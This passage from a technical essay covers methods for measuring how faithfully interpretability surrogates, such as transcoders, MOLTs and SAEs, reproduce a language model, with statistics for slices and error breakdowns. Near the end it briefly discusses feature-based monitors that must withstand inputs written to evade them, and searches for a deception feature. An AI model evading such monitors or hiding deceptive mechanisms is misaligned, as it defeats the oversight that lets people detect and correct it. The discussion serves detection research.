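Arithmetic is hard for transcoders for a different reason. They need many features to represent it. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that Anthropic's transcoders represent addition as a lookup table. One feature, for example, responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

There are 55 possible pairs of final digits, ignoring order, and each needs its own feature. About one addition in fifty involves numbers ending in 6 and 9. If additions make up one token in 10,000, the feature for this pair is active on one token in 500,000. A transcoder of limited size will learn such a rare feature late or never.

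The original network probably uses a simpler method. Lindsey and colleagues point to work suggesting that networks arrange their representations of numbers so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. If the ten final digits lay around a circle, for instance, adding 9 would be a single rotation, the same whatever the other digit was. Ten rotations would then replace all 55 features.

Their alternative, a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), is built to represent such operations directly. A transcoder feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is active. A MOLT instead applies a matrix to the input:

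output = sum over transforms t of φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx.

Here x is the MLP's input, and φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) is a gate that is zero for most transforms on any given token. UₜVₜ is the transform's matrix, stored as two thin matrices to save parameters. For example, a transform could switch on when the network is adding 9 and rotate whichever digit is present.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had significantly lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. But each active unit in a MOLT is more complex than one in a transcoder. A transcoder feature writes in one direction, while a MOLT transform can write in up to 512, and a researcher needs a separate set of SAEs to interpret its inputs and outputs.

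The more telling comparison is how each surrogate responds to small changes in its input, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as a test of mechanistic faithfulness. They compare the surrogate's Jacobian, a matrix showing how a small change in each input entry affects each output entry, with the original MLP's. In an 18-layer research model, the MOLTs matched the original substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the transcoders got worse as they grew.

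This happens because a small change to a transcoder's input can change its output only along the directions of the features already active. In the lookup table, moving an input slightly from 9 towards 8 weakens the "6 and 9" feature but does not move the output towards an answer ending in 4. In a network that rotates a digit, the same change would immediately start moving the output that way.

Neither comparison is broken down by task, so it is not yet known whether MOLTs are more faithful on arithmetic in particular. The work is also preliminary, and Lindsey and colleagues note that the transcoders' apparent limit at large scale might come from poor tuning.

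### Scoring a task

To measure fidelity on a task, a researcher needs a set of prompts with a known answer at a known token. The set should include prompts that the original network gets wrong. If it contains only prompts the network gets right, any disturbance can only lower accuracy, even one that would correct as many answers as it spoils on the full set. A control set with the same format that doesn't require the skill helps explain a drop in accuracy. For addition, the control prompts could state the sum earlier, so that the network only has to copy it. If the surrogate fails on both sets, the problem may be the format or copying rather than arithmetic.

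The surrogate runs on the whole prompt, and the researcher scores only the answer token. The useful measures at that token are the KL divergence, whether the most likely answer is correct, and the logit difference between the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. If the tokenizer splits the answer into several tokens, the researcher sums their log-probabilities. For long answers, the surrogate should also generate the whole response itself.

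Scores from different tasks become comparable after rescaling:

task fidelity = (surrogate's score − floor) ÷ (original's score − floor).

For accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the floor is the guessing rate. For the logit difference, the floor can be the score after replacing the component with its average over the task's prompts, as Makelov and colleagues do. Averaging keeps the grammar and format that all the prompts share and removes what distinguishes them. As with loss recovered, the raw scores should appear beside the ratio.

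The last step is to look at accuracy and KL together, since either can mislead alone. Suppose a researcher tests one surrogate on capital cities and on sums. Every prompt has two plausible answers, and each model behaves the same way on all the prompts in a task.

| | Capital cities | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, original | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of the right answer, surrogate | 70% | 36% |
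| KL at the answer token | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy, original | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, surrogate | 100% | 0% |
| Logit difference, original | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Logit difference, surrogate | 0.85 | −0.58 |

The KL for capital cities is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3), and for sums it is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.36) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.64). Both come to about 0.12. But the surrogate gets every capital right and every sum wrong, because the original gave the right sum a probability of only 0.6 and the surrogate lowers it to 0.36, below that of the wrong answer. On real prompts the margins would vary, so accuracy on sums would fall, but not to zero.

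The surrogate answers every capitals question correctly but keeps only 39% of the logit difference, with a floor of zero, and it would probably start to make mistakes on harder questions. KL also doesn't show whether a change helps or harms the right answer. Raising the probability of the right sum from 60% to 81% would produce the same KL of 0.12 without lowering accuracy. The logit difference is usually the most informative of the three metrics for comparing surrogates on one task, because it reflects partial damage and has a sign. KL is still useful for checking changes to tokens other than the two candidate answers.

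## Breaking fidelity down by difficulty, confidence and rarity

Researchers often score ordinary text only at tokens of a certain difficulty. The result is a score for that slice of tokens, even when people later quote it as a corpus average.

### The 50% figure

The best-known example is the 50% top-1 agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found for their largest CLT on an 18-layer model. They sampled short passages from The Pile, leaving out its books. To drop "boring" tokens, they kept only those that the original network predicted correctly with a probability below 80%. Typical examples of the tokens they kept are "luck" after "Good" in a film script and "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" in a patent.

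The filter removes tokens of which the original is nearly sure, such as the second half of a split word. A surrogate seldom goes wrong on these, so removing them lowers the score. The filter also removes tokens that the original gets wrong. This probably raises the score, because the original's first choice tends to have only a small lead over its second on those tokens. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared a language model with a compressed copy on exam questions. When the original was right, its first choice had a larger lead, and the copy changed those answers less often.

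An invented example shows how much a filtered score can differ from an all-token score. Within each group, the surrogate has the same agreement on both kinds of text, and only the mix of tokens differs.

| Token group | Agreement | Share of prose | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right, confidence 80% or more | 95% | 30% | 50% |
| Original right, confidence below 80% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
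| Original wrong | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| **Agreement on all tokens** | | **59%** | **70%** |

The filtered score is 50% on both, so calculating the all-token score also requires the mix and the other two agreement rates. The filter also keeps different tokens for different networks, because a stronger network is over 80% confident more often. Since the original is right on every token the filter keeps, the score is the surrogate's accuracy on those tokens.

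The filter is easy to leave out when quoting a result. Barez and colleagues give the figure as about 50% of prompts from The Pile, which could be read as a score on unselected text, though they do warn that it needs caveats. In one paper, Shabalin and Piotrowski measure KL on unfiltered web text but score attribution graphs on short passages selected so that the next token is rare, not a repeat, and correctly predicted by the original model.

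### Why confidence protects the top token

The margin is the logit difference between the two most likely tokens, where a logit is the score a network gives to a possible next token:

m = leader's logit − runner-up's logit = ln(P(leader) ÷ P(runner-up)).

Suppose the surrogate changes the leader's logit by a and the runner-up's by b. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

b − a > m.

If the top token has probability p, the runner-up can have at most 1 − p, so the gap m between their logits is at least ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). At 80% confidence, this is ln 4, or about 1.39. Above 80%, the surrogate has to shift that gap by more than 1.39 to change the top token.

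To turn this into a flip rate, we need to know how large the shifts are. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score how good an answer is, after storing their weights in only four bits each. They treat the shift as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which gives

chance of a flip = Φ(−m ÷ σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Applied to next-token prediction with two candidates, the formula gives:

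| Leader and runner-up | Margin | Flips if σ = 1 | Flips if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.41 | 34% | 42% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.39 | 8% | 24% |
| 95% and 5% | 2.94 | 0.2% | 7% |

A surrogate with σ = 1 would have 66% agreement on the first kind of token and 99.8% on the last, although it disturbs both equally.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a sparse surrogate was more faithful where the original model was more confident. They trained an SAE on the rows of the matrix that turns a network's last activation into logits, then swapped in the reconstructed matrix. On 10,000 web passages for each of their Qwen3.5 models, the top token stayed the same 82% to 84% of the time overall, and 97% to 100% of the time where the original margin was at least 2.

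A second test by He and colleagues shows why. They reconstructed 8,009 logit differences and sorted them into four groups by the size of the true difference. The average error was nearly constant across the groups, between 0.64 and 0.71 logits. But the share of reconstructions that had the right sign and an error below half the true difference rose from 23% in the group with the smallest differences to 97% in the group with the largest, because an error of about the same size is a smaller fraction of a larger difference.

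Confidence is only a rough guide to the margin. If the top token has a probability of 40% and every other token has 0.1% or less, the margin is at least ln 400, about 6. An 80–20 split has a margin of only ln 4, about 1.4, so its top-1 prediction is much easier to flip. Margin bins are therefore better than confidence bins for studying top-1 agreement.

The normal distribution is also only an approximation. In the reward models, 89% to 100% of flips had margins within 2σ, but the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings. For language models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted too few. In the worst case, it predicted that 24% of decisions would flip, and 38% did. Margins can also stop predicting flips when the stand-in is bad enough. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which tests image classifiers converted to run on small devices, found that the margin predicted which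 inputs would flip only when the conversion preserved accuracy. A full replacement model that changes half the top tokens may be more like the conversions that lost accuracy.

### How many close calls a text has

The number of flips depends on how many tokens are close calls as well as on how much the surrogate disturbs them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small disturbances:

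flip rate ≈ density of margins near zero × average size of the shift ÷ 2.

The density is the share of tokens per unit of margin. We divide by 2 because about half of all shifts favour the leader and can't cause a flip. If the density near zero is 0.15 and the average shift is 0.4, about 3% of top tokens change. On text with twice as many tokens near zero margin, the same surrogate changes about 6%.

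For the same reason, mean KL is a poor way to compare slices by how often the top token changes. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Within one model and corpus, this flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL, but the factor linking the two varied fourfold across models and corpora. A few tokens with very high KL can raise the mean without changing many top tokens.

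Total variation, half the sum of |P(t) − Q(t)| over all vocabulary tokens t, predicted the flip rate much better. The flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, with no fitted constant, though the match was worse on code for two models. None of the copies contained an SAE or transcoder, so researchers should check the ratio on their own surrogate. Total variation averages over token positions just as KL does, so it needs only one more column in the saved table.

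Rounding can also cause flips. With 16-bit logits, the top two tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions in Felicio's models, and the choice between tied tokens is arbitrary. Computing the final logits in 32 bits removes most of this noise.

### Rare tokens

A token can be hard because the next token is rare and so difficult to predict, or hard for the surrogate because the current token is rare and training included few activations like the ones it produces. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied the second case using public SAEs for GPT-2 small. They ran the network on single tokens, each preceded only by a start token, and measured the SAE's squared error. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the error was lower for tokens that are more frequent in web text.

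The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because rare pairs often consist of common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm blame the same kind of imbalance in the training data that makes SAEs miss rare subjects and languages. Some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Their remedy is to give every token its own learned vector w(t) and add it to the reconstruction:

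x̂ = D f + c + w(t).

The features then only have to describe what the context adds. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features to reconstruct activations as well as ordinary SAEs. On three layers of Pythia-1.4B, they cut the relative loss increase from 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% to 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. These are averages over all tokens, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rare tokens.

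Rarity has a less clear effect on predictions in running text. In the GPT-2 small experiment that compared SAE reconstructions with random errors of the same size, the tokens where the SAE did worst looked somewhat rare, but token frequency did not correlate with how much more KL the SAE caused than the random error did. This finding concerns extra KL in context, so it is compatible with the result on squared error for isolated tokens. A frequency breakdown should report both squared error and extra KL, and count frequencies in the surrogate's training text.

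### The tail of the distribution

Even within one difficulty bin, the mean KL can hide a few tokens that the surrogate matches very badly. A high percentile can reveal them, such as the 99.9th, which only one token in a thousand exceeds.

The GPT-2 results include this percentile as well as the mean. The whole distribution of KL was higher for the SAE than for random errors at every layer, so a few outliers did not cause the higher mean. But when the SAE was compared with 500 random errors at single tokens, it was about as harmful as a typical random error at many tokens and far worse at many others.

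The worst tokens are also concentrated in certain kinds of text. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that a tiny fraction of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model. Tokens where the model plans its next step made up 1.9% of the text but 14.1% of the top 1% by disagreement. If a surrogate's errors are concentrated in the same way, a study of planning could fail even when mean fidelity looks fine.

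Unlike the mean, the 99.9th percentile for a corpus is not a weighted average of the slices' values, so a researcher has to compute it from the saved rows. In a slice of 5,000 tokens, only five lie beyond the 99.9th percentile, so the 95th is a safer choice.

### Tokens chosen because the original did well

Filtering on one model's correct predictions also biases the comparison against the other model. Suppose that at every token, one of two models, chosen at random, gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the other gives it 40%. Their average losses over the whole text are the same. But if we keep only the tokens where the first model did well, the second model's loss is higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 0.69 on each of them. Keeping the tokens where the second did well would make the first look worse by the same amount.

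A surrogate's loss also rises on tokens that the original got right, because almost any disturbance there lowers the probability of the right token. Part of the loss increase on a filtered set therefore comes from the filter. Scoring the same set with random errors the same size as the surrogate's, as in the GPT-2 experiment, gives an estimate of that part. If the surrogate raises the loss by 0.40 and the random errors raise it by 0.30, most of the increase is what random errors of that size would cause.

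How harmful an SAE's error looks can depend heavily on the random error it is compared with. The GPT-2 experiment spread its random errors evenly over all directions, which makes them too mild a comparison if many directions barely affect the output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with a more realistic control. They drew two random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. The resulting KL was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same, though the match varied by layer.

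### Scoring by difficulty

The original network, not the surrogate, should define the difficulty bins. If the surrogate defined them, tokens where it wrongly became unsure would fall into the "hard" bin, which would make fidelity in the "easy" bin look better than it is. *R2R* (2025) compared a small model with a large one and found that the small model's entropy was 3.8 times as high on tokens where the two diverged. The small model's entropy is therefore useful for spotting errors as they happen, but using it to define difficulty would be circular.

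Entropy and margin are also safe in that the original model computes them without seeing the next token. Entropy bins suit KL and loss, and margin bins suit top-1 agreement. Comparisons between surrogates of several networks can take their bins from a separate reference network, so that each bin holds the same tokens in every comparison. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sorts tokens into six fixed groups by the entropy of OLMo-7B, an open model, and compares Pythia models of different sizes on those groups.

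For each bin, the results should include its share of tokens, the mean and a high percentile of the KL, and the top-1 agreement, with the random control beside them. Any filtered score should appear next to the score on all tokens, with the exact filter and the share of tokens it keeps.

Margin bins also help to explain gaps found by other cuts, such as subject or task. Suppose a surrogate's agreement is 80% on the corpus and 70% on chemistry:

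| Margin | Agreement on corpus | Share of corpus | Share of chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 75% | 30% | 35% |
| Above 2 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

If the surrogate were as good on chemistry as on the corpus within each bin, its agreement on chemistry would be 0.35 × 45% + 0.35 × 75% + 0.30 × 97% = 71%. The observed 70% is close to that, so the gap comes from chemistry having more close calls. If the observed figure were 55%, the surrogate would be disturbing predictions on chemistry more than on other text, and better training data might help.

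## Telling real gaps from noise and finding unexpected ones

A surrogate may seem less faithful on a slice by chance, or for a reason other than the slice's subject, as with the chemistry text, which only had more near-ties between the model's top predictions. Ruling out both explanations takes more text than most people expect, and a search for unexpected gaps needs a second set of documents to check any it finds.

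### How many tokens a slice needs

For n independent tokens, the uncertainty of a slice's mean KL is

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. Suppose the KL has a standard deviation of 0.6 and we want the mean to within 0.01. Then

n = (1.96 × 0.6 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 13,800.

This is about seven times as many tokens per position as Lieberum and colleagues had for the loss curves they found too noisy to read.

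Tokens from one document are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a format. A surrogate that lacks features for legal language will do badly all the way through a contract. Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also recommends for AI evaluations:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1).

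Here m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between the KLs of two tokens from the same document. With 200 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 199 = 10.95. The slice then needs about 151,000 tokens, or roughly 760 documents.

Longer documents barely help. With 2,000 tokens from each, the slice would still need about 700 documents, because the extra tokens mostly repeat information from the first few hundred.

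The correlation varies a lot, so it is better to estimate it than to assume a value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its effect on the standard error in tests with grouped questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the 9,600 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error 1.10 times as large.

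An interval of ±0.01 is also not enough to detect a gap of 0.01 reliably. The estimate will fall below the true gap half the time, and the interval will then include zero. To detect the gap 80% of the time, Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 28,000

independent tokens, or about 310,000 tokens from documents of 200 tokens each. This assumes that the researcher already knows the score for the rest of the corpus precisely, which is usually nearly true.

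### Resampling whole documents

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a separate estimate of the correlation, provided that it resamples documents:

1. List the documents that contain tokens from the slice.
2. Draw the same number of documents at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Pool the slice's tokens from the drawn documents and compute the score.
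4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single tokens would treat all 151,000 as independent and make the interval about 3.3 times too narrow.

For a simple mean, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, since a formula does the same job:

standard error = √(sum over documents of D²) ÷ n,

where D is the sum of (KL − mean KL) over the slice's tokens in one document. The bootstrap is more useful for percentiles and for ratios such as FVU.

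Both methods need a fair number of documents. *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50 groups for the formula, which tends to understate the error with fewer. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Task slices are especially at risk, because 2,000 prompts from 15 templates count as only 15 groups.

To compare two surrogates, the researcher should score both on the same documents and compute the difference within each bootstrap draw. Documents that are hard for one surrogate are usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels:

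standard error of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If each standard error is 0.010 and r is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.0045. Separate documents for each surrogate would give 0.014.

### When a few tokens dominate the mean

KL has a long upper tail, which can make both the formula and the bootstrap unreliable. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a KL of 10 and every other token has a KL of 0.05, so the true mean is about 0.06. About 14% of samples of 2,000 independent tokens will contain no extreme token. Such a sample has a mean of 0.05 and a confidence interval of zero width, because the bootstrap can only redraw tokens in the sample.

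Real KLs vary more than this, but the interval can still be much too narrow. A small pilot sample can also miss the tail, which makes the estimated standard deviation too low and the planned sample too small. Only more data will make the estimate of the mean reliable. If there is no more data, the median and 95th percentile are steadier alternatives, since a few extreme tokens hardly move them. But they can miss rare, severe failures, so it's worth listing the worst tokens beside them.

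### Gaps with another cause

Even a precisely measured gap may be attributed to the wrong cause. A gap on code, for example, may really come from late positions, uncertain predictions or the rare tokens on which Dooms and Wilhelm found higher SAE error. Lieberum and colleagues compared subsets of The Pile without matching them for length or difficulty, so we can't tell how much either contributes to the gap between mathematics and multilingual text.

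The mix of tokens can even reverse the ranking of two surrogates. In this invented example, two teams each test their own surrogate on their own text:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| KL on easy tokens | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| KL on hard tokens | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Share of hard tokens in the test text | 20% | 70% |
| Average KL on that text | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average KL if both texts had 50% hard tokens | 0.175 | 0.145 |

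A looks almost twice as good overall, but B is better on both easy and hard tokens. The same reversal can happen between two input slices for one surrogate. If A were prose and B were code, code would look worse overall even though the surrogate handled it better at both levels of difficulty.

The last row gives the two difficulty bins equal weight for both surrogates, just as a researcher can reset slice weights to match the text in a planned study. Bins can combine several causes. For example, four ranges of position and five of entropy make 20 bins. A bin that is empty for one slice has to be left out for both. If no prose passage reaches position 10,000, code and prose can't be compared there. A bin with few tokens and a large weight makes the result noisy, so the reweighting should happen inside each bootstrap draw.

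With more causes than bins can handle, a regression is easier:

KL = a + b × (1 if code, 0 if prose) + c × log position + d × entropy + e × log token frequency + noise.

The coefficient b is the gap between code and prose that remains among tokens with the same position, entropy and frequency. The regression assumes that each cause has a linear effect and that the gap is the same at every level of difficulty, so it's sensible to check the result against the gaps within a few bins. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses similar regressions to predict the size of an SAE's error at each token. It also splits the error into a linear function of the activation and a remainder. Larger SAEs shrink the linear part, but the remainder stays mostly constant, so a larger SAE may do little for slices where the remainder dominates.

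Which variables to adjust for depends on the causal relationships in the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will usually score differently on groups whose data differ. Reweighting can sometimes account for the difference, but only under assumptions about how the data arose.

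Adjusting for token position and the original model's entropy is reasonable, but adjusting for the number of active features is not. If the surrogate does worse on code because code needs more features than the surrogate can supply, that adjustment would hide the failure. Experiments, such as moving the same passage to a different position in the context, avoid much of the guesswork about what to adjust for. The unadjusted score is still the right measure of how faithful the surrogate is on code as it actually occurs.

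### Testing many slices

If a surrogate is equally faithful on 100 slices and a researcher tests each for a gap at the 5% level, about five will appear to have one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Two common corrections start from each slice's p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the slice were really no different. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported, which suits a broad search better.

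For Benjamini–Hochberg, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r at which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r ÷ number of slices,

where q is the tolerated share of false alarms. The first r slices are then the findings. Suppose there are 50 slices, q is 10%, and the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.020. Their limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, so the method reports three slices, as long as no later p-value meets its own limit. Holm's method at 5% would report only the first. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction to every comparison in a run, so that a researcher can't correct only for the comparisons worth showing. Slices that the researcher tried and dropped count too.

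Even if a slice passes the correction, its measured gap is probably exaggerated. Choosing a slice for its extreme score biases that score, much as choosing tokens because the original model did well on them biases a comparison against the surrogate. Choosing slices on one set of documents and measuring them again on another avoids this bias.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compared a language model's error rates across 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a test of long-document reading. Twenty properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points, but only one of the 20 stood out from the results of randomly shuffling the property labels among questions. Examples with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. On held-out questions, the difference was 5 points.

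Small tests also miss real gaps. In simulations with the same sample sizes, the procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and it reached an 80% detection rate only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. An audit of 115 questions that confirms no gaps is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Fidelity tests on ordinary text can usually use far more data, but tests on hand-written prompts often can't.

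Shuffling labels is also a useful check for fidelity gaps, but the researcher should shuffle them among whole documents, for the same reason that the bootstrap resamples documents. Each document should be in only one of the two sets, because otherwise the second set will partly repeat the first.

### Searching for slices nobody defined

All of this assumes that the researcher already has a list of slices. Slice discovery tries to generate the list automatically. *CASPER* (2026) reviews such methods and describes an early tool, Slice Finder, that works on data with labelled columns. Slice Finder either trains a decision tree to separate high-error examples from the rest, or tries combinations of column values and tests each for significance. It can't find slices that depend on information missing from the columns.

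*Domino* (2022) does not need columns. It represents each image as a vector in a space shared with text, groups nearby images that have similar errors, and describes each group with the nearest phrase from a large collection.

The descriptions are often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images from an object detector to 15 people and asked them to describe where the detector failed. They then collected other images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for the object. 73% of the descriptions from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from a rival method's groups and 35% from random samples of errors.

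Johnson and colleagues also found no significant link between how many images in a group fitted the description and whether the description was correct. This is probably because these methods select high-error examples. A group may contain only snowy photographs that the detector got wrong, even though the detector does well on most snowy photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same criticism and presents a tool that collects every example matching a description, including those the model gets right.

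### BehaviorBox

BehaviorBox is closer to a fidelity comparison because it looks for differences between two models. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, use it to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another:

1. They ran both models on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and papers, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each word.
2. A third model, Longformer, turned each word in its context into a vector of 768 numbers. They added the two probabilities to the end of the vector and scaled them up until they made up 70% of its total magnitude, since an SAE could otherwise ignore two numbers out of 770.
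3. They trained an SAE on these vectors, with 3,000 features and an average of 50 active per word. Because each vector combines context with performance, a feature can represent something like "opening quotation marks that the first model predicts better".
4. For each feature, they took up to 50 words that activated it most. They kept the feature only if the median difference between the models was above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability.
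5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what the words had in common and then checked the description. They corrected or discarded the bad ones by hand.

With too little scaling in the second step, the features don't reflect performance, and with too much, they group words that have similar probabilities but nothing else in common.

Similar average scores can hide differences between models. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had almost identical perplexities (the exponential of the loss per word) on the text, 9.86 and 9.80, yet comparisons between these two model families produced the most features. Llama was better at tabs and opening quotation marks, and OLMo at the spaces between sentences. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the base version's, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features, including the "were" in phrases like "if you were".

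Tjuatja and Neubig first filtered features by a t-test on the mean difference. This kept features where one model had a significantly better mean but was not consistently better from word to word, so they switched to medians.

The main weakness is that the example words come from the text used to train the SAE. After labelling, Tjuatja and Neubig removed words that didn't fit the labels and recomputed the differences. In the comparison of Llama 2 7B and 13B, five of the 13 listed features then fell below both cutoffs. One of them, descriptions of landscapes, had a median difference in probability of only 0.003.

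Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight features on new text by checking whether the model that predicted a particular string better also wrote it more often. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level. By my calculation from their p-values, all six remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, but only three do after Holm's. The features also change with the SAE's random starting weights, so they suggest pooling several runs.

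### Using slice discovery on a surrogate

No published work appears to use slice discovery to find where an interpretability surrogate is unfaithful. The closest work uses the surrogate to define the slices. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) treats each SAE feature as a concept and averages a language model's benchmark scores, weighted by how active the feature is on each question. The paper notes that this can find gaps only for concepts the SAE represents. The method is therefore a poor way to find the SAE's own gaps, because a kind of text for which the SAE has no features would have no slice.

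BehaviorBox avoids this problem by taking its vectors from a separate model, and it would need only small changes. The original network and the surrogate share a tokenizer, so the unit could be the token instead of the word. The researcher could add the logarithm of the KL to each vector, along with the two probabilities, to capture disagreements about tokens that didn't come next. Using the logarithm keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the SAE's training.

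The confirmation step needs the most care. Suppose a feature's 50 top tokens are closing brackets in deeply nested Python, with a mean KL of 0.9. The researcher would write a rule, such as every closing bracket at depth three or more, and apply it to new files, including the brackets the surrogate handles well. If the mean KL is 0.12, against 0.10 on other code tokens of similar difficulty, the search mostly found the brackets the surrogate handles worst. If it is 0.6 and an interval from resampled files stays well above 0.10, the gap is real and the slice belongs in the standard breakdown.

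A token-level search will miss differences that only appear when a surrogate writes its own text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding them. It groups similar prompts, collects responses from an original and a modified model, and has a language model propose one difference per group from about 20 response pairs. A second language model then scores how well held-out responses fit the proposed difference, without knowing which model wrote them. The method keeps the differences that pass a significance test on these scores after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

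On one set of 135 prompt groups, the method confirmed about 108 differences after a model was retrained to reason at length, and about 41 after an edit to a model's stored knowledge. If it were used to test a surrogate instead of a modified model, it would probably work best when the surrogate is already good. A full replacement model that changes half the top tokens would differ from the original on almost every prompt, so a list of confirmed differences would do little to locate the problem.

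## Deciding which gaps undermine an interpretability conclusion

A fidelity gap undermines a conclusion only if the conclusion depends on the inputs where the gap occurs. A researcher therefore has to state the claim about the original network first, then ask where the surrogate must be faithful for the claim to hold.

| Claim about the original network | Inputs on which the surrogate must be faithful |
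|---|---|
| These features led to this answer on this prompt | That prompt, and small changes to it |
| The network does this task by these steps | The task's prompts, and versions altered so that the answer changes |
| The network has no mechanism of this kind | Rare and unusual inputs on which the mechanism would be active |
| A monitor that watches these features will catch this behaviour | Every way the behaviour can come about, including inputs written to evade the monitor |

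### Claims about a task

Altered prompts matter because a surrogate can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If every prompt in an IOI test had "Mary" as the answer, a surrogate that always answered "Mary" would get every prompt right. Swapping the names in half the prompts would make it fail on those prompts.

Fidelity on a task can also vary a lot by layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on its own task prompts, Gemma Scope SAEs with about 100 active features per token left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 53% at layer 22. The same SAE collection could therefore support a claim about early layers much better than one about layer 22.

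An average over the task's prompts can hide failures too. In an informal study of the same network, researchers built a circuit of about 1,000 SAE features and error nodes for subject–verb agreement, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", which needs a plural verb next. They measured how much of the network's preference for the correct verb survived when they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average. The mean score was 0.83, but the score is a ratio, and its denominator was close to zero on the many prompts where the network barely preferred either verb. When they kept only the prompts with a clear preference, the mean fell to 0.53 and the scores formed two clusters. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so a claim that the network does the task this way would be wrong for about half of them.

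### Claims that something is absent

Finding no deception feature in a surrogate is good evidence only if the surrogate would probably have had one. Let p be the researcher's initial estimate of the chance that the network has the mechanism, and d the chance that the surrogate would show it if so. After an empty search,

chance that the mechanism exists = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If p is 20% and d is 90%, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 2.4%. If d is 8%, the chance only falls to 18.7%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing from the search.

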